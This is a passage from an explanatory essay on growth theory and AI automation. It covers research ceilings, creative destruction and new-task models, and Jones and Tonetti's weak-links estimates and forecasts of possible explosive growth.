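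The six-year result therefore depends heavily on recent software trends remaining a good measure of what research effort can achieve. It also assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it does not predict when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding, since people who doubt the explosion mostly doubt that the last tasks will be automated quickly.

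Fast progress in software also has to reach the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks while output still needs physical ones. The direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the AI can also speed up research into physical tasks and physical productivity has no fixed maximum. The network in Davidson and colleagues' model includes links from AI to research into physical tasks, so the strength of those links matters as much as the returns to software research.

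If a singularity began in research, there would be little sign of it in economic statistics beforehand. Trammell and Korinek note that theories of such a singularity predict a nearly discontinuous change, so continued steady growth is only weak evidence against them.

### Research that more effort cannot speed up

Semi-endogenous theory is one of two main explanations for why growth has stayed steady while research effort has risen. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* (Trammell 2025) covers the other. In second-wave models, a constant number of researchers per product makes each product steadily cheaper to produce. When population grows, firms invent more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Population growth therefore leads to more variety but not to ever-faster growth.

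Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by showing that improving even individual goods has taken more and more research. Trammell thinks this leaves the rival explanation open, because firms may improve a product until progress gets difficult and then replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement, while the number of products still rises with population. His best guess is that ideas becoming harder to find explains most of the fall in research productivity, but not all of it.

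Trammell also found a serious problem with the rival models. They assume that people can make up for less variety by consuming more of the remaining goods. If society made fewer products, it could concentrate the same researchers on them, and each product would improve faster. In nearly all the published models, this gain outweighs the lost variety so strongly that shrinking the range quickly enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Any country, and perhaps any large firm, could have started doing this long ago, and he considers it implausible that economic growth has been so wasteful. If it has been, automated researchers could make growth extremely fast just by coordinating better than competing firms do, even if they were no more numerous or able than earlier human researchers.

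Alwyn Young's 1998 model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on one product add almost nothing. In the extreme case, no number of researchers can push the growth rate of ideas above some ceiling. This is plausible for work in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, and Trammell doubts that any team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. The estimates of λ/β do not rule out such a ceiling. As Trammell and Korinek explain, the data are consistent with both exponents being high or both being very low, and more research adds much only if both are high.

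With such a ceiling, automated research alone raises growth at most to a higher constant rate. Combined with automated production, it leads to a Type I explosion instead of a singularity. If research raised the growth of ideas to a ceiling of 2 per cent a year, the fully automated example economy would be growing by 35 per cent a year after three decades. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, it would be growing by 94 per cent a year, faster than at the same point in the example that reaches a singularity after 43 years.

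Trammell and Korinek reply that the ceiling may depend on technology. Faster chips and larger AI systems could shorten each experiment or extract more from it, so the maximum growth rate would rise with Z. An explosion would then depend on how quickly that maximum rises, and they say people can only speculate about this today.

Data may limit research too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that researchers need information from real economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job, and that extra computation may be a poor substitute for it. Recent AI models were trained on the vast amount of text on the internet, but further progress may require data on skills that nobody has written down. In that case, the scarce input to research is data, which grows with economic output rather than with the number of virtual researchers.

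This is a strong objection to an explosion that runs on software alone. Research would be limited by an economy that still needs human workers, no matter how high λ/β is within software. The objection is much weaker if production is automated too, because output then grows quickly and generates more data. The condition in the table already assumes that research inputs grow only as fast as output, and a singularity still follows when α is close to one.

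### Rewards for innovation

Even if faster research is possible, firms may not want to pay for it. In the theory of creative destruction, an innovator profits from a new product or process only until someone else improves on it. Suppose an innovation earns 10 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If a rival replaces it after 20 years on average, the innovation is worth about 100. It is worth about 9.5 if the average wait is a year, and less than 1 if the average wait is a month. As innovations arrive faster, the value of each one shrinks towards zero, so firms stop investing before growth can explode.

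Aghion and colleagues give a version in which every innovation takes two steps. Machines can do the first, but the second needs human researchers. Faster machines shorten the time before the next innovation arrives, which reduces what firms can earn from the human step. Automation can therefore lower growth, and growth tapers off in the limit where innovations follow each other without delay. Trammell and Korinek add that many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research, for simplicity, and still predict steady growth. In those models, automating research has no effect because a shortage of researchers never limited growth.

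The argument is weaker where innovators do not depend on temporary monopoly profits. Governments, universities and philanthropists can pay for research that earns nothing, and a firm that repeatedly improves its own product mostly displaces its own earlier versions. In the two-step version, research becomes unattractive partly because people still have to do some of it. If machines did both steps, the cost of an innovation could fall along with the reward. In a review of the model, Trammell adds that copying ideas, which also cuts innovators' profits, could face bottlenecks too.

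Creative destruction also doesn't stop capital from producing more capital. If firms stopped innovating when machines became able to do all production, the example economy would still grow by 16 per cent a year as long as people kept saving.

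## Steady growth from better machines and new tasks

The simplest steady path in Aghion and colleagues' model requires that machines never improve at a task after taking it over. But tractors and computers did improve, and many of today's jobs did not exist a century ago. Two other groups of models explain the Kaldor facts, one by adding better machines and the other by adding new work for people.

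### Better machines as a counterweight to automation

*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, by Benjamin Jones (a co-author of Aghion's model) and Xiaojie Liu (2024), models machines that take over more tasks and also get better at the tasks they already do. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, automation raises capital's share and better machines lower it, so growth can be balanced when automation is still far from complete.

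Let ψ be the amount of an automated task that one unit of capital does. Leaving Z at 1, output in the task model becomes

Y = [b^(1−ρ) (ψK)^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

and capital-augmenting technology is

A_K = ψ (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity between tasks and is below one. Automation lowers A_K, as before, and a higher ψ raises it. For A_K to stay constant, as Uzawa's theorem requires, the two effects must cancel:

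growth rate of ψ = (db/dt) / ((1−σ) b).

If firms also automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, A_L grows at a constant rate g, and the condition simplifies to g(1−b)/b. Both Kaldor facts then hold exactly at every date, whether machines do half the tasks or nearly all of them. Aghion and colleagues mentioned this fix but did not work it out.

In this form, the repair requires an odd pattern of progress, in which machines improve more slowly as they take over more tasks. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, machines must improve by 2 per cent a year when they do half the tasks, by 0.5 per cent when they do 80 per cent, and by 0.2 per cent when they do 90 per cent. With σ at 0.5, they could never become more than four times as good as they were when they did half the tasks.

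### When machines are better at some tasks than others

That limit disappears if the productivity of machines differs between tasks, as Jones and Liu assume. A machine that has just become worth using is usually worse at its task than older machines are at theirs. Because tasks are complements, firms have to devote a lot of capital to the tasks these newer machines do. This can hold A_K constant even though every machine keeps getting better.

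For example, suppose machines improve at the rate m in every task, and the share of tasks at which their productivity is below any level ψ is proportional to ψ^κ. A firm automates a task once a machine does it as cheaply as a person, which happens when ψ reaches ψ* = r/w, the rental price of capital divided by the wage. Spending on each task is proportional to its price raised to the power 1−σ. Once automation is well advanced, adding up the spending gives

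labour income ∝ w^(1−σ) (ψ*)^κ

capital income ∝ r^(1−σ) (ψ*)^(κ+σ−1) · κ/(1−σ−κ).

Since ψ* equals r/w, dividing the second line by the first leaves only κ/(1−σ−κ). Capital's share of income is therefore constant:

α = κ/(1−σ).

The economy as a whole behaves as if the elasticity between capital and labour were one, although the elasticity between tasks is lower. Jones and Tonetti make the general point that capital and labour are easier to substitute when firms can change which tasks they automate. Output per worker grows at α times the combined growth of machine quality and capital per worker, and on a balanced path this gives

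g = αm/(1−α).

With σ at 0.5 and κ at one-sixth, capital's share is one-third. A κ of one-sixth means that in half of all tasks, machines are at most 1/64 as productive as in the task they do best. If machines improve by 4 per cent a year, income per person grows by 2 per cent. The table compares this economy with the earlier example, in which machines never improved. People save 21 per cent of output in both economies.

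| Tasks automated | Capital share, constant machines | Capital share, improving machines | Growth, improving machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 21% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 27% | 33% | 2.0% |

Moving from the first row to the second takes about a century. In that time capital's share rises by five percentage points, whereas in the earlier example it nearly tripled. Growth rises by 0.4 percentage points, about as much as American growth did after 1929. The model therefore no longer requires automation to have been almost complete by 1900.

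The two kinds of progress in this example need no coordination, because when machines improve faster, they become cheaper than people in more tasks, and firms automate faster too. Jones and Liu also build a version in which automation itself results from innovation. But firms' choices produce an exact balance here only because the hard tasks follow a power law. Any κ between zero and 1−σ gives steady growth, but nothing in economics guarantees that the tasks follow a power law.

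### How well the explanation fits the data

American equipment became cheaper relative to consumption by 3.8 per cent a year, close to the 4 per cent improvement in the example. The price of all investment goods, including buildings, fell by only 2 per cent a year, which would give growth of 1 per cent. Better machines may therefore account for only part of past growth, unless official price indexes leave out much of the improvement.

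Jones and Liu infer the automated share and the average productivity of machines from industry data, assuming that nothing else raised productivity. Jones and Tonetti report that in manufacturing this average has grown little since 1960. In the revised version of their work, they estimate that capital's productivity in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Both can be true because the average also depends on which tasks are automated. In the example, machines improve by 4 per cent a year in every task, but once most tasks are automated their average productivity hardly moves, because each newly automated task adds a machine with low productivity.

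The fall in A_K that Jones and Tonetti measured in American private business is harder to explain. Taken at face value, it means that automation has more than offset the improvement in machines. Part of the measured fall may come from official statistics, which count a better computer as more capital and so include some of its improvement in K instead of A_K.

### Explosive growth with better machines

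Growth in the example can explode if κ is above 1−σ, because so few tasks are then very hard for machines that these tasks no longer limit output. With σ at 0.5, this happens if machines are less than four times worse at the typical task than at their best one. Labour's share then goes to zero and growth accelerates without limit (a Type I explosion), although people still have some work at every date.

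Even with a lower κ, growth stays steady forever only if there are always tasks at which machines are almost useless. If there is a hardest task and machines keep improving at it, they eventually do it more cheaply than people, and b reaches one. Further improvement in machines then leads again to a Type I explosion, or to a singularity if machines also do the research.

Explaining steady growth and stable factor shares with better machines therefore does not rule out a singularity. In Aghion and colleagues' simplest path, the stock of ideas had to stay constant before full automation and start growing after it, but here machines can improve at the same rate throughout.

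### New tasks for people

The other explanation of the Kaldor facts is that people move on to new work. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models two competing kinds of innovation. One lets machines do tasks that people used to do, and the other creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

The tasks lie along a line, with newer ones further to the right. Production uses the tasks between N−1 and N, and machines can do those up to a point I. A new task moves N to the right and makes the oldest task obsolete, so the range of tasks always has length one. Automation moves I to the right. The automated share is therefore

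b = 1 − (N − I).

One worker produces e^(ai) units of task i, so people are more productive in newer tasks. Machines are equally good at every task they can do. If N and I advance at the same speed, b stays constant and so does A_K. Labour-augmenting technology is proportional to e^(aN), so it grows at the rate

g = a · dN/dt.

Growth is balanced, as Uzawa's theorem requires, and both Kaldor facts hold exactly at every date. The share of tasks that are automated does not rise, even though automation continues indefinitely.

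Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, a is 2, and innovators replace 1 per cent of the range of tasks each year. Output then grows by 2 per cent a year. If one unit of capital does 0.09 units of a task and people save as before, capital is worth three years of output, and it earns one-third of income when machines do 30 per cent of the tasks. People then do each new task for 70 years, and machines do it for the next 30 before it disappears.

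### How prices pull the economy back

Steady growth requires N and I to move at the same speed, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that profit keeps their speeds equal. Automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which lowers labour's share and makes new tasks for people cheaper and more profitable to introduce.

The process in the example depends on two cost savings. An innovator who automates the next task saves the difference between the cost of doing it with people and the cost of doing it with machines. An innovator who creates a new task saves the difference between the cost of doing an old task with machines and the cost of doing the new one with people. Suppose a burst of automation shifts two more tasks in every 100 from people to machines. The same capital is now spread over more tasks, so its rental price rises by 15 per cent, while wages fall by 7 per cent. The table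 shows how the savings change.

| | Saving from automating the next task | Saving from creating a new task | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 30% | 65% | 33% |
| Just after it | 10% | 72% | 38% |
| After capital adjusts | 28% | 65% | 36% |

Just after the burst, automation pays much less and new tasks pay more, so researchers have a reason to switch to creating new tasks. As they do, N grows faster than I and the automated share falls back. In the last row, people have accumulated enough capital to bring its rental price back down. Wages are then about 1 per cent higher than they would have been without the burst, and the incentive to create new tasks is much weaker but remains.

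These savings apply at one moment, but scientists in Acemoglu and Restrepo's full model choose between the two kinds of research according to the profits they expect over an innovation's whole life. After a single burst of automation, the economy returns to its old path. If automation research becomes permanently easier, the economy settles on a new path with a larger share of tasks automated and a smaller labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the stabilising force may not be strong enough.

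### When new tasks lose the race

The stable path exists only if capital is expensive enough relative to labour in the long run. Otherwise machines end up doing every task. In the example, a unit of a task costs 1.23 when a machine does it, while a unit of output costs 1, so an economy run entirely by machines would have higher costs than one that keeps creating tasks for people.

The rental price of capital is 11.1 per cent a year in this economy. If it fell below 9 per cent because investors accepted a return about two points lower, full automation would become cheaper. Capital could then grow faster than new tasks raise the productivity of labour. The automated share would go to one and labour's share to zero.

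Even then, growth would not explode in the original model, because machines do not get better at their tasks. An explosion also requires machines to keep improving or to do the research.

Improvements in machines can cause the first change as well as the second. In the example, machines that were 23 per cent better would make full automation profitable even at the old rental price. If machines improved by 1 per cent a year, they would reach that point in about 21 years. The date depends on the example's numbers, but the problem is more general. The stable path cannot last if machines keep getting better at every task, unless something makes newer tasks harder for them. New tasks alone therefore do not explain how growth could stay steady through two centuries of improving machines.

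### Evidence on new work

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that new work matters. In *New Frontiers*, they compared job titles in successive American censuses and found that about 60 per cent of people employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has been mainly in highly paid professions, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services.

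The example economy replaces work faster than this. By 2010, machines would have taken over every task that people did in 1940, so all work in 2018 would be new. The model can match the 60 per cent figure if innovators replace about 0.6 per cent of tasks a year and people have a larger productivity advantage in each new task. Large amounts of new work are therefore compatible with 2 per cent growth, but only if job titles are a reasonable guide to tasks.

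Autor and colleagues also used patents to separate innovations that automate an occupation's tasks from those that complement what it produces. New work appeared more often where complementary innovations were common, and less often where automation was common. This need not contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo, who expect automation to encourage new tasks. Their mechanism works through wages and capital costs across the whole economy, so automation in one occupation could lead to new work in another, and comparing occupations cannot show whether it does.

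A second finding is harder to reconcile with a stable race between automation and complementary innovation. Over the last four decades, automation has reduced labour demand in the affected occupations more strongly than before, while complementary innovations have not raised it any more strongly. The fall in the labour share since 2000 is consistent with automation being ahead, but it does not show whether the economy is temporarily off its old path or moving to a new one.

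### Whether new tasks raise output

Jones and Tonetti doubt that new tasks belong in a model where tasks are complements. A wider range of tasks lets people do more kinds of useful work when tasks are substitutes, but when they are complements, each added task is one more that has to be done before anything is finished. If 100 workers do all the tasks and the range of tasks grows by 10 per cent, output rises from 100 to 110 when tasks are substitutes with σ = 2, but falls to 83 when they are complements with σ = 0.5.

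Acemoglu and Restrepo's model avoids this loss because each new task replaces an old one, so the range of tasks stays the same length. Output rises whenever the new task costs less than the one it replaces. The objection applies to models that add tasks without removing any.

Jones and Tonetti prefer to assume that the list of tasks is fixed and that people invent new procedures for them. Tilling the soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand or with a tractor. In this approach, a new procedure has the same effect as a more productive machine or worker.

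In these terms, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model makes a strong assumption. Machines do its oldest tasks and people do its newest, so replacing an old task with a new one amounts to giving work back to people. Jones and Tonetti rule out any given task going from machines back to people, which seems right for tilling or spot-welding. New tasks can restore labour's share only if the economy stops needing some of what machines do and starts needing something else that people do better. A programmer's job is new, but the case for the model is weaker if programming is just a new way of doing calculation and record-keeping.

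In *The Rise of the Machines* (2022), David Hémous and Morten Olsen use new products instead of replacement tasks. The products are substitutes, so greater variety raises output and Jones and Tonetti's objection does not apply. Low-skilled workers help make each new product until a firm automates their part, but few firms find this worthwhile while wages are low. As growth raises wages, a larger share of innovation goes to automation, the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled pay widens, and labour's share falls. When calibrated to the United States, the model reproduces the paths of this pay gap, the labour share and labour productivity.

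In the long run, new products arrive fast enough to keep the automated share below one, and growth and factor shares stabilise again. This model explains the recent fall in labour's share without an outside shock, which Acemoglu and Restrepo's stable path cannot do. In the model's original form, growth cannot explode however cheap machines become, because production and research still need high-skilled workers. Letting machines replace those workers too would remove that limit.

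## The case that weak links explain the past and slow any explosion

Better machines can keep growth steady while automation is still far from complete. Whether they did depends on the share of tasks that machines do and how fast machines improve at them. No statistical office publishes either figure, so Jones and Tonetti estimate both for the United States since 1950 and then run a similar model into the future. They conclude that most past growth depended on automation and that growth will now speed up, but slowly, because tasks are complements and output depends on the ones that improve least.

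Jones calls such tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about the essay, asks whether anyone in 1970 who foresaw the fall in computing costs would have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth.

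### Where the gains from automation come from

Jones and Tonetti start from the usual task model with complements, but let machines and people both improve, at different rates in different tasks. If K_i units of capital and L_i workers do task i, the amount done is

X_i = ψ_K K_i + ψ_L L_i,

where ψ_K and ψ_L are the productivity of capital and labour in that task. As in Jones and Liu's model, a firm automates a task when a machine's work, at r/ψ_K, becomes as cheap as a person's, at w/ψ_L.

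A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the cost of doing it by hand, so the switch itself saves nothing. Suppose a task costs 100 by hand and the machine's cost falls by 4 per cent a year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches 100, and ten years later the task costs 66. Automation matters because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

If s_K is capital's share of income and g stands for a growth rate, total factor productivity (whose growth is the Solow residual) grows at the rate

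(g_Z + g_ψL) + s_K (g_ψK − g_ψL).

The first bracket is the growth the economy would have if machines improved only as fast as people. The second is how much faster machines improve than people, and it adds to growth in proportion to capital's share of income. If machines improved but firms automated nothing new, that share would fall, and each further improvement would add less to growth.

### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

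To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti start from labour-augmenting technology, A_L. In the March 2026 version of their paper, it grew by 2.3 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, automation accounts for at least x/(1−σ) of that growth, where σ is the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3.

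No data on x existed, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, having considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and had done in some form since at least 1950. It then estimated what fraction of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results. For private business, the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023, which makes x about 1.7 per cent a year.

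Automation accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, of the growth in A_L, which leaves −0.1 points for better workers and general progress combined. Yet total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Since capital's share averaged 35 per cent, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap is more than 3 points in every sector studied.

The finding that people have barely improved since 1950 leaves out gains from education, because the official statistics already count a better-educated workforce as more labour. To illustrate the finding, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

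The method assumes that the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task still done by people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but hard for machines. This defence fits calculation better than farming or loading ships, where machines took over heavy physical work.

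The automation rate is a more serious weakness. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT to estimate it the key "weak link" in their results. ChatGPT's estimate depends on how finely the task list divides the work. A list with ten entries for steps in assembling an engine and one for managing the factory will give a higher automated share than a list with one entry for assembly and ten for management. Jones and Tonetti also show that if the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and better workers and general progress could explain nearly all productivity growth. Machines may still have had a lead in that case, but a minimum so close to zero would no longer be evidence of one.

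The estimates have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, the smallest lead in any sector was 5 points instead of 3. Jones and Tonetti reissued the paper in November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

If the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, Aghion and colleagues' simplest steady path cannot describe the postwar economy. With machines that never improve and σ at 0.5, a rise in that share from 33 to 81 per cent would have multiplied capital's share of income by six. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share was 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in 1975 and 2000, and 42 per cent in 2023. Better machines could have offset the effect of automation while capital's share was stable, but the rise after 2000 is more surprising, because automation slowed slightly in those years. In the model, effective capital must have grown more slowly in that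 period, either because machines improved less or because firms bought fewer of them. The rise may also have little to do with machines, since the calculation assumes perfect competition and so counts monopoly profits as income from capital.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much productivity growth the country would have lost if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their historical pace. For the industries with shorter records, they freeze automation in 1987. The figures for the machines' lead and for lost growth are all minimums.

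| Sector and starting year | Machines' lead, points a year | Productivity growth, per cent a year | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Farming, 1950 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 57% |
| Retail, 1987 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 50% |

In the frozen economy, Baumol's cost disease drives capital's share of private business income from about a third to almost nothing. By then even very large improvements in machines hardly raise output. The loss is smaller in sectors where automation stops in 1987, partly because it has less time to build up.

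The result is less sensitive to σ than to the automation rate. The loss in private business is 57 per cent at σ = 0.1 and 134 per cent at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss if the automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate.

The share of past growth due to automation depends on the definition. It is zero if only the moment of switching counts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts it at around half. Under the freeze, it is 87 per cent. Jones and Tonetti compare the problem with asking how much growth comes from new firms, because that answer depends on how long Apple counts as new. The freeze is an accounting exercise, not a prediction of what a ban on automation would have done, because inventors who could not replace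 workers would have worked on something else.

### Unlimited ability at some tasks

If better machines were worth little without further automation, then even a superintelligent machine might be worth little outside the tasks it can do. Aghion and colleagues had made this argument from natural limits, by which growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti put numbers on it. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending, and machines become infinitely productive at them while nothing else changes. Those tasks drop out of the production function, since they can no longer hold anything up. Output rises by the factor

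(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table gives this factor for three groups of tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer earns half of all labour income, or a third of output.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
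| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work makes the country only about a fifth richer, whereas if σ is 1, infinite productivity in any group of tasks, however small, makes output infinite.

These static calculations understate the long-run gain because they leave workers in their original jobs. If the people who used to do cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, twice as many people would do those jobs. If capital also grew in step with output, output with σ at 0.3 would rise to 2.7 times its original level, instead of 1.19 times. That gain equals about 50 years of growth at 2 per cent, but it is still finite. The weak links limit output, which can rise further only if something improves them.

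An AI might do that through research, for example by designing better robots. But research also has steps that are hard to improve, and according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that these steps limit what AI can add to the production of ideas. An experiment that takes a year to run still takes a year, however quickly an AI designs it. The argument from natural limits therefore rules out an explosion only if some essential task, in production or in the research that would improve it, stays hard permanently. If the hard tasks only take longer to improve, natural limits could delay an explosion but would not rule it out.

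### The feedback from automation to ideas

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti let research determine how fast machines improve. A fixed share of output funds research, which adds to a stock of ideas, Q. More ideas make machines better at every task they can do, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, with λ/β at one-third. In the calibration based on private business, 1 per cent more ideas makes machines about 4 per cent better and workers half a per cent better.

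The strength of the whole loop is a single number, Φ, which Jones and Tonetti call the degree of dynamic increasing returns. Roughly, if output rises by 1 per cent, the extra research eventually raises it by a further Φ per cent. If capital's share settles at s_K, and θ_K and θ_L are the percentage improvements in machines and workers from 1 per cent more ideas, then

Φ = (λ/β) (θ_L + θ_K s_K/(1−s_K)).

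As with the earlier loop between ideas and capital, growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one and the population grows at the rate n, output per person grows in the long run at

g_y = Φn / (1 − Φ).

With capital's share at 36 per cent, Φ is 0.95 for private business. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth is then 19 per cent a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate.

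A value so close to one makes the forecast fragile. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that connects Φ to data:

Φ ≈ (g_ψL + x/(1−σ)) / g_Y,

with workers improving by 0.5 per cent a year and total output, including the part due to population growth, rising by 3 per cent. The table applies it to three automation rates: half of ChatGPT's estimate for private business, the estimate itself, and a rate typical of the computer industry.

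| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With σ at 0.3, growth switches from levelling off to exploding at an automation rate of 1.75 per cent. ChatGPT's estimate of the rate is 1.7 per cent, and no survey of task lists could be precise enough to distinguish the two. Φ was above one in the main calibration of the January version but below one by March. If the true rate is half the estimate, long-run growth per person is only about 1.3 per cent a year, and automation causes no lasting acceleration.

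### Two speeds and three endings

The near-term results vary less than the long-run ones. In the private business calibration, growth rises from 2 per cent in 2020 to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant 2 per cent growth. In the January version, the gain was 4 per cent after 20 years and 19 per cent after 40. Whether Φ is slightly above or below one makes little difference for decades, because each round of the feedback takes a long time and people still do the tasks that limit output.

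Some of this acceleration may come from a fading drag on productivity rather than from the feedback. To fit the postwar data, Jones and Tonetti need a drag on general productivity of 0.6 per cent a year, which might reflect a worsening use of resources. They assume that it fades slowly to zero, which would eventually add at least 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the entire rise between 2020 and 2075.

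The second calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is then about 2. In the simulation, growth starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Even in this case, income takes almost 40 years to become infinite, and it never does if some essential tasks always need people. Growth did not actually reach 4.2 per cent in 2020, so all these dates would be later by the number of years after 2020 that it takes for machines everywhere to start improving like computers.

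According to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest case in a later draft, with σ at 0.2, has growth of 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then. He attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, and reads Jones's slower calibration as putting it in the 2040s or later.

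Both calibrations have three possible endings, which differ only in how good machines are at the hardest tasks:

- If machines have some ability at every task, rising wages eventually make it worthwhile to automate the last one. Capital's share goes to 100 per cent and income becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share goes to zero and growth falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.
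- If machines are useless only at the very last task, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share stays near 36 per cent, because the hard tasks follow a power law, as in the example based on Jones and Liu's model. Growth then depends on Φ.

In the private business calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so an economist in 2095 with complete data on growth and factor shares since 1950 could not tell whether the economy was heading for infinite income or for stagnation.

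This greatly limits what anyone can infer from the Kaldor facts. All three paths fit the same history, because that history comes from the first 81 per cent of tasks and the outcome depends on the last few. In this model, a century of steady growth is therefore not evidence against a singularity. A rise in growth to 3 or 4 per cent would not be evidence for one either, since growth also rises for decades on the path that ends in stagnation. Past data can inform estimates of the speed, through the automation rate and the elasticity between tasks, but only if both stay similar in the future. Learning about the outcome would require studying the hardest tasks directly.

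However, the warning period could be shorter than 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as computers did, the same three endings diverge within four decades.

### Double-digit growth by the 2030s

Jones thinks growth over the next 25 to 30 years will probably fall somewhere between a large acceleration and business as usual, and that it could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth rates above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They say this is not a forecast, but they have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

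Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, and they accept the theory of explosive growth. They write that a textbook model with automation and innocuous-looking parameters will produce it, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their first argument is that few people, if asked directly how rich the country will be, would predict the output that such growth implies. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles output in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 per cent multiplies it by 10 in 15 years and by 100 in 30.

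They then list five conditions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. AI must make technology advance explosively by automating research.

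The first two conditions are the strongest, and they restate the weak-link argument. The last is stricter than the theory requires, since full automation of production in the example economy raised growth from 2 to 16 per cent without any technical progress afterwards. The condition on cyberattacks also has support, because Jones argues that weak links could bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay the benefits. Damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm, and an AI needs to be superhuman at only one thing to cause it.

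In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published economic scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and others. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. That growth rate is more than twice the 2030 rate in Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration, and about the level at which Moll and Imas would lose their bet. Growth stays in single digits in the other two scenarios, "modest" and "substantial", and Moll and Imas cite this in support of their view.

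In a rough calculation with Jones and Tonetti's model, output per worker grows at about x/0.7 plus the half a per cent by which people improve, if σ is 0.3 and factor shares are stable.

| Growth of output per worker | Remaining tasks automated each year | Time to halve the tasks left to people |
|---|---|---|
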